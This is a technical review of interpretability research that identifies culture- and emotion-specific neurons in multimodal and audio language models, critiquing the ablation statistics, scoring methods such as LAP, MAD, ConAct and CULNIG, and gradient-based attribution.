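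That may be right, but the gains could also come from disturbing the model in any way. A mask can't lower the score on a question that the model already gets wrong, but it may change the answer to the right one. Qwen gets only 43% of the Amharic test questions right, so this applies to more than half of them. It also scored 12 points lower on the Amharic test questions than on the half used to find neurons, and 10 points lower on the Bulgarian ones, so the test halves may contain an unusual number of questions that it only narrowly gets wrong. Gains under several masks add little evidence for pruning, because every mask is tested on the same questions and the same few answers may be changing each time.

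The random mask raised Pangea's average accuracy by 1.02 points, and the LAP masks raised it by 1.00. A gain of that size evidently doesn't require removing culture-related neurons.

### Is ConAct really better than MAD?

Zhao and colleagues report no error bars. The models answer deterministically, so rerunning the test would give the same numbers, but those numbers are still uncertain because a different set of equally good questions would have produced a different average, as Wang (2025) explains in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*.

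The flip rate makes it possible to estimate this error. A mask changes the score on a question by −1, 0 or +1, and the score can change only if the answer does. If $f$ is the flip rate, $\Delta$ the average change in accuracy and $N$ the number of questions, the standard error of the average self-effect is at most about

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{f - \Delta^2}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.126 - 0.055^2}{5196}} \approx 0.005$$

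for ConAct in Qwen, or half a percentage point. This treats all questions alike. If the published figure is an average in which each of the 25 cultures counts equally, the small cultures carry more weight and the error rises to about 0.6. Some flips are from one wrong answer to another and leave the score unchanged, so the true error is probably a bit smaller than either number.

ConAct's self-effect of −5.52 is therefore at least nine standard errors from zero, and its lead over LAP and LAPE in Qwen and Pangea is also far too large to be luck. The lead over MAD is much smaller. The next table shows it on three measures, in percentage points, with positive numbers in ConAct's favour:

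| Model | Self-effect | Self-cross gap in accuracy | Self-cross gap in flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.88 | 1.55 | 2.29 |
| Pangea-7B | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | −0.07 | −0.17 | 0.77 |

If the two masks' effects on a question are unrelated, each of these leads has a standard error of roughly 0.6 to 0.9 points. Wang's rule of thumb for comparing two models on the same questions gives a similar figure, about 0.7. The 0.88-point lead in Qwen's self-effect could therefore easily be chance. The 1.55-point lead in the accuracy gap is borderline, at around two standard errors, and the lead in the flip-rate gap is stronger, at about three. None of the differences in Pangea or LLaVA is convincing on its own.

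These estimates could be off in either direction. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing two systems question by question, which reduces the error if both tend to fail on the same questions. ConAct and MAD masks for the same culture quite likely tend to cause errors on the same questions, because some answers are easier to disrupt than others. But for the 0.88 to be significant at the usual 5% level, the two masks' effects on individual questions would need a correlation of about 0.6 or 0.7.

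Having several questions about the same picture, by contrast, increases the standard error. If a mask disrupts the model's recognition of a building, the model may get every question about that building wrong, so two questions about one picture provide less information than two about different pictures. Miller found that correcting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test, where each passage has many questions. CVQA has about two questions per picture, so the standard error here should increase by less than 50%.

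A direct calculation from the individual answers would settle most of this, and it would take little work because the models have already answered the questions. For example, in research on language neurons, *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* compared each ablation with a matched random one on the same 100 examples and tested the paired differences for significance.

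My reading of these numbers would be too generous to MAD if it ignored where ConAct's lead comes from.

In Pangea, the two scores damage the target culture almost equally, and nearly all of ConAct's advantage comes from doing less damage to other cultures. In Qwen, the smaller effect on other cultures accounts for a little under half of ConAct's advantage. For a researcher who wants to change one culture's answers without changing the others, less damage to other cultures is more useful than more damage to the target.

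In LLaVA, it isn't certain that either score finds culture-specific neurons. Both accuracy gaps are less than a point and only about two standard errors from zero. The flip rates are somewhat more encouraging, since ConAct masks change 9.6% of answers on their own culture and 7.6% on others. However, many of those changes do not make the answers worse.

### Did the margin work for the expected reason?

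Zhao and colleagues expected ConAct to beat MAD in Qwen and Pangea, where many neurons have a spread across cultures that exceeds their mean, but not in LLaVA, where almost no neurons do. The results fit this expectation. ConAct's accuracy gap was 1.55 larger than MAD's in Qwen and 0.75 larger in Pangea, but 0.17 smaller in LLaVA.

This support is weaker than it looks. Pangea's language component is built on Qwen2-7B, the direct predecessor of the one in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so the three models amount to little more than two independent cases. The label "high-variance" is also doubtful. The average neuron's standard deviation across cultures is 0.020 in LLaVA, 0.017 in Pangea and 0.015 in Qwen, so LLaVA varies most. Qwen has far more neurons whose spread exceeds their mean, but this must be largely because more of its neurons seldom fire. ConAct and MAD had similar effects in LLaVA, but they drew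 their neurons from noticeably different layers, so they probably did not pick the same ones.

### How good are the masks?

The fixed size of the masks makes it hard to say how many culture neurons there are. ConAct labels a quarter of Qwen's decoder neurons as culture-sensitive, twice as many as the 65,101 whose spread across cultures exceeds their mean. The ablations test each mask as a whole, so a few hundred top-ranked neurons could cause most of its effect. Switching off the top tenth of a mask and the remaining nine tenths separately would show whether they do.

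Some masks are also based on very little data, because only correctly answered questions count towards a neuron's firing probability. Pangea correctly answered only 22 of the 101 Japanese questions in the identification half, which is worse than guessing, and Zhao and colleagues attribute the unusual results of its Japanese mask to this. Qwen's mask for Japan is based on 39 questions, compared with about 600 for the Spanish-speaking group. Estimates from few questions are noisier and so more likely to be the highest of the 25 by chance, so ConAct probably assigns too many neurons to cultures with few correctly answered questions.

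Zhao and colleagues describe the models' performance on the two halves of the data as similar, which is true on average but not for every country. Pangea got 34% of the Sri Lankan questions right in the identification half and 62% in the test half, and for Pakistan the figures are 38% and 63%. Differences this large would be very unlikely if the researchers had split about 220 questions at random, so the halves may contain different kinds of question for these countries.

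The halves may also share pictures, because the paper does not mention keeping questions about the same picture together. If the split ignored pictures, roughly half of the test questions would be about a picture that had already been used to choose the neurons. Part of a mask's effect could then come from neurons that respond to particular pictures, but such neurons are unlikely to explain the whole result, since each culture has dozens of pictures.

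### What the culture labels measure

In CVQA, Romero and colleagues use knowledge that people in a region generally share, such as knowledge of its dishes, places or history, as a proxy for culture. They label each question with a country and a language. Using such proxies is common. *CultureMINE* (2026), a survey of the field, found that 72.8% of papers use language as their main proxy for culture and 22.2% use a country or region.

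Anthropologists have long objected to treating countries as cultures. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) applies the objection to language-model benchmarks and argues that national labels hide ethnic, linguistic and religious differences within a country. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) argues more mildly that national labels are useful proxies but show only part of a culture.

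The labels in the culture-neuron study illustrate the problem. All the questions for France come from its Breton-language set, so the "French" neurons are neurons for pictures and questions chosen by people familiar with Brittany. The study groups Spanish speakers in seven countries as one culture but splits Chinese speakers in China and Singapore into two. It includes Urdu speakers in India in the Indian group and puts those in Pakistan in a separate one.

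Not every question needs cultural knowledge. One example from Romero and colleagues is a question about the colour of the T-shirt worn by the youngest person in a group, which a model could answer without knowing anything about the country. Translation into English also doesn't completely remove language from the test, because names such as Makar Sankrant remain in the options, and a neuron could respond to their spelling.

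The mix of topics could also cause errors. Romero and colleagues did not require the same balance of topics for every culture, and an unusually large number of the Bengali questions, for example, begin with "how". If one country's set has more food pictures than the others, a neuron that responds to food in general will fire more often for that country, and ConAct may select it as a culture neuron. Switching it off would hurt that country's score more than the others', just as switching off a real culture neuron would. Comparing food questions only with food questions from other countries would remove this confusion, but it would leave even fewer questions per culture.

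## Why do some methods select neurons that serve every concept?

In their culture study, Zhao and colleagues suggest that LAP and MAD cause off-target damage because they often capture neurons "linked to shared or generic multimodal cues". Such neurons might help the model process any picture or follow any multiple-choice instruction. This is an interpretation, because they did not test for generic neurons directly. One test would be to switch off the neurons in each mask on a control dataset of picture questions that need no cultural knowledge, such as the colour of a T-shirt. If switching off the neurons in Norway's LAP mask changed as many answers there as on Norwegian questions, those neurons would be generic.

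Without that test, damage to other cultures could also come from neurons that a few related cultures share, or from masks that contain many of the same neurons. Still, the formulas and published numbers make it fairly clear how each score can select unspecific neurons.

### Frequent neurons win on frequency alone

Zhao, Koehn and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, split a neuron's firing probability into several parts. For a single language, their formula reduces to

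$$P_n^{(c)} = m_n + b_n^{(c)} + \varepsilon_n^{(c)}$$

where $m_n$ is how often neuron $n$ fires on average, $b_n^{(c)}$ is how much more or less it fires for concept $c$, and $\varepsilon_n^{(c)}$ is noise from the limited number of examples. LAP ranks neurons by the whole sum. MAD subtracts the average and ConAct subtracts one concept's value from another's, so $m_n$ cancels in both.

Under LAP, a neuron with a baseline of 0.70 outranks one with a baseline of 0.60 for every culture, unless the second neuron's preference for some culture exceeds the first's by more than 0.10. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average neuron's firing probability has a standard deviation of 0.015 across the 25 cultures. Differences that large should therefore be rare, and the LAP masks for different cultures should consist mostly of the same neurons.

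Zhao and colleagues do not report how much the masks overlap, but their ablation results are consistent with substantial overlap. If all 25 masks were identical, each culture would suffer the same loss under every mask, and the average effect on the target would equal the average effect on the others. Under LAP in Qwen, the flip rates are 17.05% for the target and 17.21% for the others. LAP also produces vertical stripes in the study's chart of accuracy changes, meaning that a given culture's accuracy changes by a similar amount under every mask. The overlap is inferred from the small spread and the nearly equal effects, but the inference is fairly safe.

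### Pictures and instructions fill most of the count

The culture study pools picture and text tokens to calculate each neuron's firing probability. In Qwen2.5-VL, a 448-by-448-pixel picture contributes 256 tokens. The fixed instructions around each question are about 30 words, or perhaps 36 tokens, and the question with its options might add another 30 tokens. By these estimates, about 80% of the tokens come from the picture and about 10% from instructions that are the same in every prompt. A neuron that responds to edges, faces or the words of the instructions can therefore have a high firing probability without responding to culture.

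This favours generic neurons under LAP. MAD and ConAct should mostly cancel the effect, because the instructions and the ordinary content of photographs are similar for every culture, but the cancellation could fail if picture sizes differ between cultures. Suppose a neuron fires on half of all visual tokens and a tenth of text tokens, whatever the culture. Its firing probability is 0.42 with 256 visual tokens and 66 text tokens, and 0.48 if the picture is twice as wide and twice as high. The difference is almost four times the average neuron's standard deviation across cultures, so if one culture's contributors uploaded larger photographs, MAD and ConAct could select neurons for that culture that respond to pictures in general. The paper does not give picture sizes by culture or mention resizing, so it is unknown whether this happened.

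Other studies avoid part of this problem by counting fewer tokens. The multilingual emotion study excludes the instructions. Zhou (2026), in *FearCaut-Qwen*, searched the same Qwen model for neurons that respond to the emotion of a scene, and measured each neuron only at the last token of the prompt, which has the same form for every picture. When Zhou used the first token of the answer instead, a simple classifier identified the emotion 66% of the time at the first layer, because that token already indicates the model's answer. At the last prompt token, its accuracy at the same layer was 25%, which is chance for four emotions. Zhou's frequency score also subtracts the average frequency for the other emotions, which removes the baseline that dominates LAP.

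### LAPE returns to frequency at the end

LAPE should penalise neurons that fire equally for all cultures. But the culture study's version selects its final neurons from the low-entropy pool by firing probability, so a neuron in that pool that fires often is likely to enter many masks, as with LAP.

The entropy step removes more neurons when the pool is smaller, but the culture paper is unclear about the pool's size. It describes the pool both as the lowest-entropy 5% of the neurons that pass the activity filter and as at most five times the size of a mask. Under the first description, if fewer than a fifth of the model's neurons passed the filter, the pool would be too small to fill even one mask, and every culture would get the same neurons. *Neuron-Level Emotion Control in Speech-Generative Large Audio-Language Models* (Zhao, Ulgen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same procedure and defines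 the pool as five times the size of the mask, or 5% of all neurons for a 1% mask.

Even then, the entropy step may exclude very few neurons. The activity filter keeps any neuron with at least one firing probability in the top 5% of all values. If each neuron fired equally often for every culture, exactly 5% of neurons would pass, all of them would enter the pool, and LAPE would select the same neurons as LAP. When firing varies more between cultures, more neurons pass the filter and the entropy step can exclude more of them.

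In Qwen, a LAPE mask changes under 5% of answers and a LAP mask changes 17%, so the two methods did not select the same neurons. A likely reason is that entropy depends on how much a neuron's firing rate varies across cultures relative to its mean. With a standard deviation of 0.015 across 25 cultures, a neuron that fires half the time has an entropy of about 3.2184, and one that fires 90% of the time about 3.2187, against a maximum of 3.2189. Both are practically unspecific, but LAPE's entropy step would discard the more frequent one first, whereas LAP selects the most frequent neurons. In LLaVA, the LAPE masks did equal damage to the target culture and to other cultures, as would be expected if the masks for different cultures were nearly identical.

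### MAD admits quiet neurons and shared ones

MAD removes the baseline, but it can still select neurons that matter for other cultures. Some of these, like N4 in the earlier example, are barely active for the target culture but active for the others, so switching them off mainly affects the others.

Such quiet neurons can't account for most of the effect of MAD's masks, because in Qwen these masks lower the score for the target culture by 4.64 points and for other cultures by only 1.31. The study does not count these neurons. Ranking neurons by the signed difference and repeating the ablation would show how much of the 1.31-point drop they cause.

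Neurons shared by a few cultures also get high MAD scores. A neuron that fires on 40% of tokens for two cultures and 5% for the other 23 scores 0.322 for both, almost as high as the 0.336 it would score if it fired that often for only one. It would probably enter both masks, so ablating either mask would affect both cultures. Its ConAct margin is zero. But Zhao and colleagues note that switching off the neurons for Egypt also had a considerable effect on the Oromo questions from Ethiopia, and they discuss this as a finding for both MAD and ConAct. Ablating masks that share no neurons can still affect related cultures if a neuron fires most for one culture but the model uses it for both.

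When two languages' masks overlap, as the Swedish and Danish ones do in the study by Gurgurov and colleagues, intervening on one language's neurons unavoidably affects the other somewhat. This does not mean that the neurons serve every language.

### The comparison has to hold the task constant

Subtracting a baseline helps only if the baseline contains everything except the concept. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) includes an experiment whose baseline, random text, does not meet this condition. The researchers scored neurons in a text model by the size of their contribution to a layer's output, both on random text and on questions from HellaSwag, a multiple-choice reasoning test. They then switched off fewer than 30 neurons with the largest difference between the two scores.

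Accuracy fell by 14.0 points on HellaSwag and by an average of 18.6 points on five other tests, including 34.3 on TriviaQA, which asks factual questions and has no answer options. The neurons are therefore not specific to HellaSwag, and they probably handle something that most of the tests require and random text does not. Zhao and colleagues avoid selecting such neurons by comparing cultures on the same kind of question, so the task requirements are the same on both sides of the comparison.

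The same experiment shows that high average activity doesn't make a neuron important. Switching off the same number of neurons with the highest average contribution lowered performance by only 0.3 points, about as little as switching off random ones. So LAP may select neurons that every answer depends on, or neurons that have little effect on any answer.

### Emotions in speech

Both outcomes occur in the study of emotion neurons by Zhao, Schuller and Sisman. They tested three audio-language models, which accept speech as well as text, on recordings from three datasets. The model hears a clip and chooses one of five emotions, and the researchers shuffle the order of the options each time so that a preference for option 1, say, cannot favour any emotion. They masked 0.5% of the neurons for each emotion. The table gives average changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

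| Model | Score | Self-effect | Cross-effect | Self-cross gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | LAP | −7.62 | −7.33 | −0.29 |
| | LAPE | +1.04 | +0.04 | +1.00 |
| | MAD | −13.09 | +0.19 | −13.28 |
| | ConAct | −13.50 | +1.75 | −15.25 |
| Kimi-Audio | LAP | +0.27 | −0.55 | +0.83 |
| | LAPE | −0.81 | −0.92 | +0.10 |
| | MAD | −13.63 | −1.27 | −12.36 |
| | ConAct | −11.65 | +0.44 | −12.09 |
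| Audio Flamingo 3 | LAP | −34.62 | −35.30 | +0.68 |
| | LAPE | −6.49 | −1.88 | −4.61 |
| | MAD | −15.17 | −1.96 | −13.21 |
| | ConAct | −14.63 | +0.70 | −15.33 |

Random masks changed accuracy by about half a point or less. LAP's masks had almost no effect in Kimi-Audio and a moderate one in Qwen, but they destroyed Audio Flamingo 3's ability to do the task. On the MELD dataset, Zhao and colleagues report that LAP's masks lowered Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy by 36.4 points from 49.4%, which leaves 13%. Guessing would give 20%. With shuffled options and equal numbers of clips per emotion, a model that still chose an option each time would be unlikely to score so low, so many of its outputs probably contained no valid answer. This is stronger evidence of generic neurons than anything in the culture study, where the masked models generally kept to the answer format.

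Amplifying the same neurons in Audio Flamingo 3, rather than switching them off, lowered accuracy on the target emotion by only 0.18 points. The model seems to need these neurons for any answer, but strengthening them doesn't help it recognise an emotion.

MAD and ConAct find far more specific neurons in all three models. ConAct's gap is about two points larger than MAD's in Qwen and Audio Flamingo 3, while MAD's is 0.27 larger in Kimi-Audio, a negligible difference. ConAct has the larger gap in six of the nine combinations of model and dataset. Its lead comes mainly from the cross-effects, as in the culture study. MAD damages the target emotion slightly more in two of the three models.

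### Are these neurons for recognising an emotion or for naming it?

The gaps for emotions are three or four times as large as those for cultures, but the two tests are not equivalent because the concept in the emotion task is also one of the possible answers. If a mask only makes the model less likely to answer "angry", accuracy on angry clips will fall, and accuracy on other clips will rise because the model mislabels fewer of them as angry.

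The positive cross-effects under ConAct fit this explanation. On MELD, a ConAct mask in Qwen lowers accuracy on the emotion it targets by 19.6 points and raises accuracy on the other four by an average of 3.4 points each. Overall accuracy falls by only 1.2 points, so the model makes about as many correct choices as before but distributes them differently across emotions.

Signal detection theory separates these possibilities by measuring false alarms as well as correct detections. Zhou uses it to study whether Qwen2.5-VL-7B declares earthquake-damaged buildings unsafe. Adding an internal "fear" signal raised the share of unsafe buildings the model identified from 27.0% to 75.7%, but only because the model became more likely to answer "unsafe"; it got slightly worse at telling safe buildings from unsafe ones. The emotion study reports only accuracy on clips of each emotion, which corresponds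 to correct detections. To show that the neurons help recognise anger, it would also need to report how often the model answers "angry" to other clips before and after the ablation.

### From recognising emotion to producing it

The speech-generation study by Zhao and colleagues has no answer options, so it partly avoids this problem. The researchers asked three models to repeat neutral recordings in a happy, angry, sad or surprised voice, and doubled the gate outputs of the selected neurons. Two automatic judges then decided whether the result conveyed the intended emotion. Because the researchers amplified the neurons, positive self-cross gaps indicate specific ones. Each cell gives the gap in percentage points according to the two judges, and ConAct appears in this paper under its earlier name, CAS:

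| Model | LAP | LAPE | MAD | ConAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | −0.25 / −0.03 | −0.39 / −0.77 | +1.81 / +2.30 | +3.93 / +3.65 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | +0.09 / −0.23 | −0.10 / −0.01 | −0.05 / −0.18 | −0.12 / +0.31 |
| Kimi-Audio | +1.17 / +1.22 | +0.16 / −0.94 | −0.88 / +0.02 | +1.38 / +6.70 |

The earlier pattern recurs clearly only in Qwen. In MiniCPM-o, none of the scores has much effect. In Kimi-Audio, LAP does better than MAD according to both judges, but the judges differ by more than five points on ConAct. Zhao and colleagues conclude that ConAct and MAD find the more effective neurons, which is reasonable for Qwen but overgeneralizes about MAD.

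Amplifying LAPE's neurons in Qwen strengthened other emotions slightly more than the target. It also raised the word error rate, a measure of how far the spoken words depart from the original, from 19.0% to 34.7%, so these neurons evidently affect what the model says as well as how it sounds. Doubling the output of ConAct's neurons also raised the error rate, to 29.7%, and tripling it raised the rate to 204%. The rate can exceed 100% when the model adds many words of its own.

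Twenty listeners compared clips from Qwen with and without amplification of the neurons ConAct selected. On average, they chose the amplified version as the better match for the intended emotion 62% of the time and the original 27%.

### Larger masks do more damage off target

In the emotion-recognition study, small masks already affected the target emotion more than the others. Larger masks did more damage to both the target and the other emotions, so the researchers settled on 0.5%. In the speech-generation study, the effect on the target emotion was weak at 0.1% and grew at 0.3% and 0.5%. At 1%, the masks also began to affect other emotions, and the mask for happiness raised the success rate for sadness by 4.4 points.

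Zhao and colleagues attribute the off-target effects of large masks to generic or shared features. Both experiments used ConAct, which puts each neuron in at most one mask, so overlap between masks cannot be the cause. The neurons added as a mask grows have smaller margins, so they fire almost as often for another emotion as for their own. This makes them less selective by definition, but not necessarily generic, because the margin compares only the two emotions for which a neuron fires most often.

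Mask size therefore complicates comparisons between studies. The culture study used masks twice as large as those in the emotion studies, and it had 25 concepts instead of five. Its ConAct masks together cover a quarter of the decoder's neurons, compared with 2.5% for five emotions at 0.5% each. They probably include much lower-ranked neurons, and smaller masks might have reduced the damage to other cultures.

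### A few dozen examples may be enough

The ranking needs few examples. In the speech-generation study, neurons chosen from 10 successful conversions per emotion had weak and inconsistent effects, while 20 to 50 gave a clear pattern. Using 100 did not strengthen the effect on the target emotion much, but it reduced the effects on other emotions. This contradicts the paper's introduction, which says that more examples may increase interference. In the multilingual study, effects stopped improving at about 50 correctly recognised clips per emotion.

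If picture questions behave similarly, most masks in the culture study had enough data, but those for Japan in Pangea and Qwen did not.

A method can have a stable effect while selecting different neurons. For speech generation, Zhao and colleagues selected neurons twice, once from examples that an automatic judge had rated successful and once from examples that human listeners had. On average, only about a fifth of the neurons in the two sets matched. The set based on human judgments was still fairly specific, with self-cross gaps of 2.5 and 2.8 points compared with 3.9 and 3.7 for the automatic set, and its neurons were in similar layers. A neuron's inclusion in a mask is therefore weak evidence about its individual role.

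### Other recordings, speakers and languages

A neuron can also look specific to an emotion because of something particular to one dataset, such as its microphones or the way its speakers act. Zhao and colleagues tested for this by finding emotion neurons in one dataset and switching them off on another. Switching off an emotion's neurons still tended to impair recognition of that emotion most, but the size of the effect depended on which dataset the neurons came from and which they were tested on. Neurons for neutral speech transferred least reliably. They suggest that the model may recognise neutral speech by the absence of other emotions, and if so, there may be no stable set of neutral neurons to find.

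In the speech-generation study, the effect also transferred unevenly to new speakers. It stayed strong for anger and positive for surprise, but dropped noticeably for sadness and almost disappeared for happiness.

The multilingual study by Zhao and colleagues covers 12 languages and four models. When they applied ConAct separately to eight of the languages, the masks for the same emotion overlapped little between languages. The Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared neurons by the number in either mask, was mostly below 0.10. At an index of 0.10, each mask shares about 18% of its neurons with the other. This is still far above chance, because two random masks that each contain 0.5% of the neurons would have an index of about 0.0025.

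The study also estimates that between 30% (in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B) and 59% (in MiniCPM-o 4.5) of the top-ranked neurons' preference for an emotion stays the same across languages. The rest is particular to a language or to its recordings, which can't be separated because each language has only one dataset. The activation patterns depended at least as much on whether speakers were acting or talking naturally as on how closely related the languages were.

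Combining evidence from the eight languages gave better masks. In Kimi-Audio, the best mask from a single language had an average self-cross gap of −13.7 across all 12 languages, and the combined mask reached −17.6. In Audio Flamingo 3, the gap went from −5.8 to −9.9. In the other two models, it improved by less than half a point.

The combined score for each neuron is its average score across languages minus a penalty for variation between them:

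$$s_n = \mu_n - \lambda\sigma_n$$

A small penalty worked best, and the study uses $\lambda = 0.3$. When $\lambda$ rose above about 1, the masks became much less effective, and at about 3 they worked about as well as random masks. A strong penalty on variation across languages favours neurons with equally weak preferences in every language over neurons with strong but variable ones, so it can also select unspecific neurons.

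### Pictures and words can trigger different neurons

Pooling picture and text tokens also assumes that a model uses the same neurons for a piece of knowledge no matter how the question refers to its subject. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split*, tested this by asking about the same facts with only the name of a person or thing, with a picture and a phrase such as "the person in the image", and with both a picture and the name. They ranked neurons by their contribution to the answer word, so the ranking does not depend on how often a neuron fires.

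In the vision-language model InstructBLIP, the neurons that contributed most for the name alone barely overlapped with those for the picture (0.018 among the top 50 and 0.022 among the top 1,000). Adding the name to the picture hardly changed which neurons contributed most, with an overlap of about 0.93 between the picture alone and both together. In Qwen-VL, the overlap between name and picture was higher, at around 0.3.

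If other models behave like InstructBLIP, the masks in the culture study may contain mainly neurons that the model uses when given a picture, and may miss those it would use to answer a text question about the same festival or dish. But the overlap of 0.93 could also arise because some neurons contribute strongly whenever there is a picture, whatever it shows, and so appear in both lists. Comparing the lists for different people or objects would show whether the neurons are specific to the knowledge or common to all pictures.

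Fu and colleagues also edited the neurons to teach the models new facts, and the results suggest that the two routes are less separate than the overlaps imply. After they edited only the picture-triggered neurons in InstructBLIP, the model gave the new answer to 87% of text-only questions and 84% of questions with pictures. After the same kind of edit, LLaVA gave the new answer to only 64% of text-only questions, compared with 89% of questions with pictures.

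## Does causal attribution isolate concept-specific neurons?

An activation-based score measures when a neuron fires, so a later ablation is needed to show whether the model uses it. An attribution score directly estimates the neuron's contribution to the answer, so neurons that fire without affecting the answer should rank low. But a high-ranking neuron isn't necessarily specific to a concept. A neuron that helps the model output an option letter contributes to every multiple-choice answer, so it can rank high on questions about Iran, Norway and algebra.

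*Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (Yamamoto, Kumon et al., 2025) tested attribution on questions about everyday life in different countries. Its method, CULNIG, combines an attribution score with two control datasets. In six language models, it found small sets of neurons whose removal sharply lowered scores on cultural questions, usually with much less damage to other language tasks. When neurons were selected without the controls, removing them did far more damage to unrelated abilities in some of the models.

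### Estimating an ablation from a gradient

The direct way to measure a neuron's contribution is to ablate it alone and run the model again. CULNIG also counts coordinates in the attention blocks as neurons, which gives Gemma-3-12b, one of the six models, about 1.13 million neurons. Ablating each one separately on the 12,701 questions that CULNIG uses to find neurons would take about 14 billion runs.

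A gradient gives an estimate for every neuron at once. Let $P(u)$ be the probability of the correct answer when a neuron's activation is $u$ and everything before it stays the same. If its actual activation is $a$, the gradient $P'(a)$ is the slope of the curve at that point. Following the slope back to zero in a straight line gives

$$P(0) \approx P(a) + P'(a)\,(0 - a), \qquad\text{so}\qquad P(a) - P(0) \approx a \cdot P'(a)$$

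The score is therefore activation times gradient. If a neuron's activation is 2.0 and the gradient is 0.03, zeroing it should lower the probability by about 0.06, for example from 0.70 to 0.64. With a gradient of −0.03, zeroing it should raise the probability by the same amount. A negative activation can also give a positive score. An activation of −0.2 and a gradient of −0.1 give a score of 0.02, although a method that counts firing would ignore this neuron.

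Yamamoto and colleagues adapted the score from *Mitigating Biases for Instruction-following Language Models via Bias Neurons Elimination*, in which Yang, Kang and colleagues (2023) used it to find neurons behind biased answers. Scoring all the neurons took at most four hours per model on one high-end graphics processor, or on two processors for the largest model.

### When the estimate fails

The straight-line estimate is accurate only if the curve doesn't bend much between the actual activation and zero. Suppose the gradient in the example is 0.03 at an activation of 2.0 but rises steadily to 0.09 as the activation approaches zero. The average slope is then 0.06, so zeroing the neuron lowers the probability by 0.12, twice the estimate.

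Integrated gradients, the method behind the knowledge neurons of Dai and colleagues, use this average slope:

$$a\int_0^1 P'(\alpha a)\,d\alpha = P(a) - P(0)$$

For a single neuron at a single token, this is exactly the effect of zeroing it. In practice, researchers approximate the integral in steps, each of which needs its own pass through the model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* used ten passes, but got better results from RelP, which needs only one. RelP treats the nonlinear parts of the network as linear functions fitted to the current input, then multiplies activation by gradient as before.

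The choice of method may not matter much for the highest-ranked neurons. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), RelP and integrated gradients agreed on 44 of the top 50 neurons in Pythia-1b, a small language model, for one grammatical task.

Saturation causes a related error. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99, raising the answer's logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) barely changes that probability, so the gradient is tiny. A neuron that adds 2 to the logit gets an estimate of 0.02, but removing it would lower the probability by 0.06. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found similar failures where attention weights were saturated. They also found neurons that help the answer by one route through the network and harm it by another. If the two effects nearly cancel, a small error in either can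 make the estimate far too small. They recommend using the estimate to make a shortlist, then testing it with real interventions.

The estimate also depends on where a researcher reads the neuron's value. Yamamoto and colleagues describe taking the gate's output before SiLU. If that value is −3, SiLU turns it into −0.14, which is the amount that zeroing the neuron removes. But the slope of SiLU at −3 is about −0.088, so multiplying the value by the slope gives an estimate of +0.26, which has the wrong sign and is nearly twice as large in magnitude.

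Zhang and Wang (2026) found in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that most of the error in gradient estimates comes from further along in the network. They compared these estimates with real interventions, mostly on attention heads, in which they replaced activations with those from an altered prompt. For the five most important components, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of true effects, depending on the model and task. Errors were largest for factual recall, between 42% and 69%, which suggests the estimates may also be unreliable for cultural questions. The overall ranking was more reliable than the individual estimates, but its correlation with the true ranking still varied between 0.35 and 0.72.

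*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) also found large errors. Estimates for the connections between components explained only 27% of the variation in their true effects and were, on average, about twice as large as those effects. However, a few components can account for most of the error. In a test on GPT-2 in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), four components accounted for 80% of the total, so measuring a few components exactly can improve the estimates a lot.

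### Neurons that act together

Like ablating one neuron at a time, a gradient measures each neuron's effect while all the others keep working, so it misses interactions between neurons. If either of two neurons is enough to supply a fact, both get low scores, even though removing both destroys the answer. If the fact needs both neurons, each score includes the full effect, and their sum overstates what removing the pair would do. Zhang and Wang show that a joint intervention adds a correction for every pair of components, and a mask of 8,087 neurons has about 33 million pairs.

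*Fairness Pruning* (2026) zeroed the neuron that responded most to changes in a person's demographic group. This shifted a measure of bias by only about 0.1 percentage points, and five of nine generated texts stayed identical. The paper concludes that the rest of the circuit compensates. That is possible, but the score used to choose the neuron measures how much it responds, not how much it affects the output, so the neuron may have had little effect in the first place.

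Researchers can still use attribution to choose a mask despite these problems, because the later ablation actually removes the neurons. However, the problems can cause the mask to miss important neurons.

### How CULNIG chooses neurons

The questions come from BLEnD, a benchmark of everyday knowledge in 16 countries and regions. One asks for a common snack for preschool children in the UK, with cookie, egg, fruit and jelly as the options. Yamamoto and colleagues used questions about food, sport and working life to find neurons, and questions about education, family and holidays to test them. This split is more demanding than dividing similar questions at random, because a neuron that encodes only facts about British snacks won't help the model answer questions about British schools.

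CULNIG then works as follows:

1. It computes activation times gradient for every neuron at every token, takes the largest value in each question, and adds these up over all questions. Each question counts in proportion to the probability that the model gives the correct answer.
2. It repeats this on the same items with the question deleted, so that only the options and the instructions for answering remain. It subtracts the second score from the first.
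3. It keeps the top 1% of MLP neurons and the top 0.2% of attention neurons by this difference.
4. It drops every neuron that is in the top 1% on CountryRC, a simple reading task. A passage might mention that Matthew applied for internships in two countries and got one of them, and the question asks which country he went to. The model has to handle the country's name but needs no knowledge of its culture.

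The remaining neurons are "culture-general", meaning they contribute to questions about many cultures. To find neurons for one country, CULNIG uses only that country's questions, keeps the top 0.3% of all neurons instead, applies the CountryRC filter, and adds a comparison between countries.

Here is an invented example with three neurons:

| Neuron | Score with question | Score without question | Difference | Score on CountryRC |
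|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer format | 0.050 | 0.049 | 0.001 | high |
| Country names | 0.030 | 0.001 | 0.029 | high |
| Cultural knowledge | 0.020 | 0.002 | 0.018 | low |

Attribution alone ranks the format neuron first and the knowledge neuron last. Subtraction moves the format neuron to the bottom because that neuron is just as useful when there is no question to answer. The country-name neuron then ranks first, but the reading task removes it.

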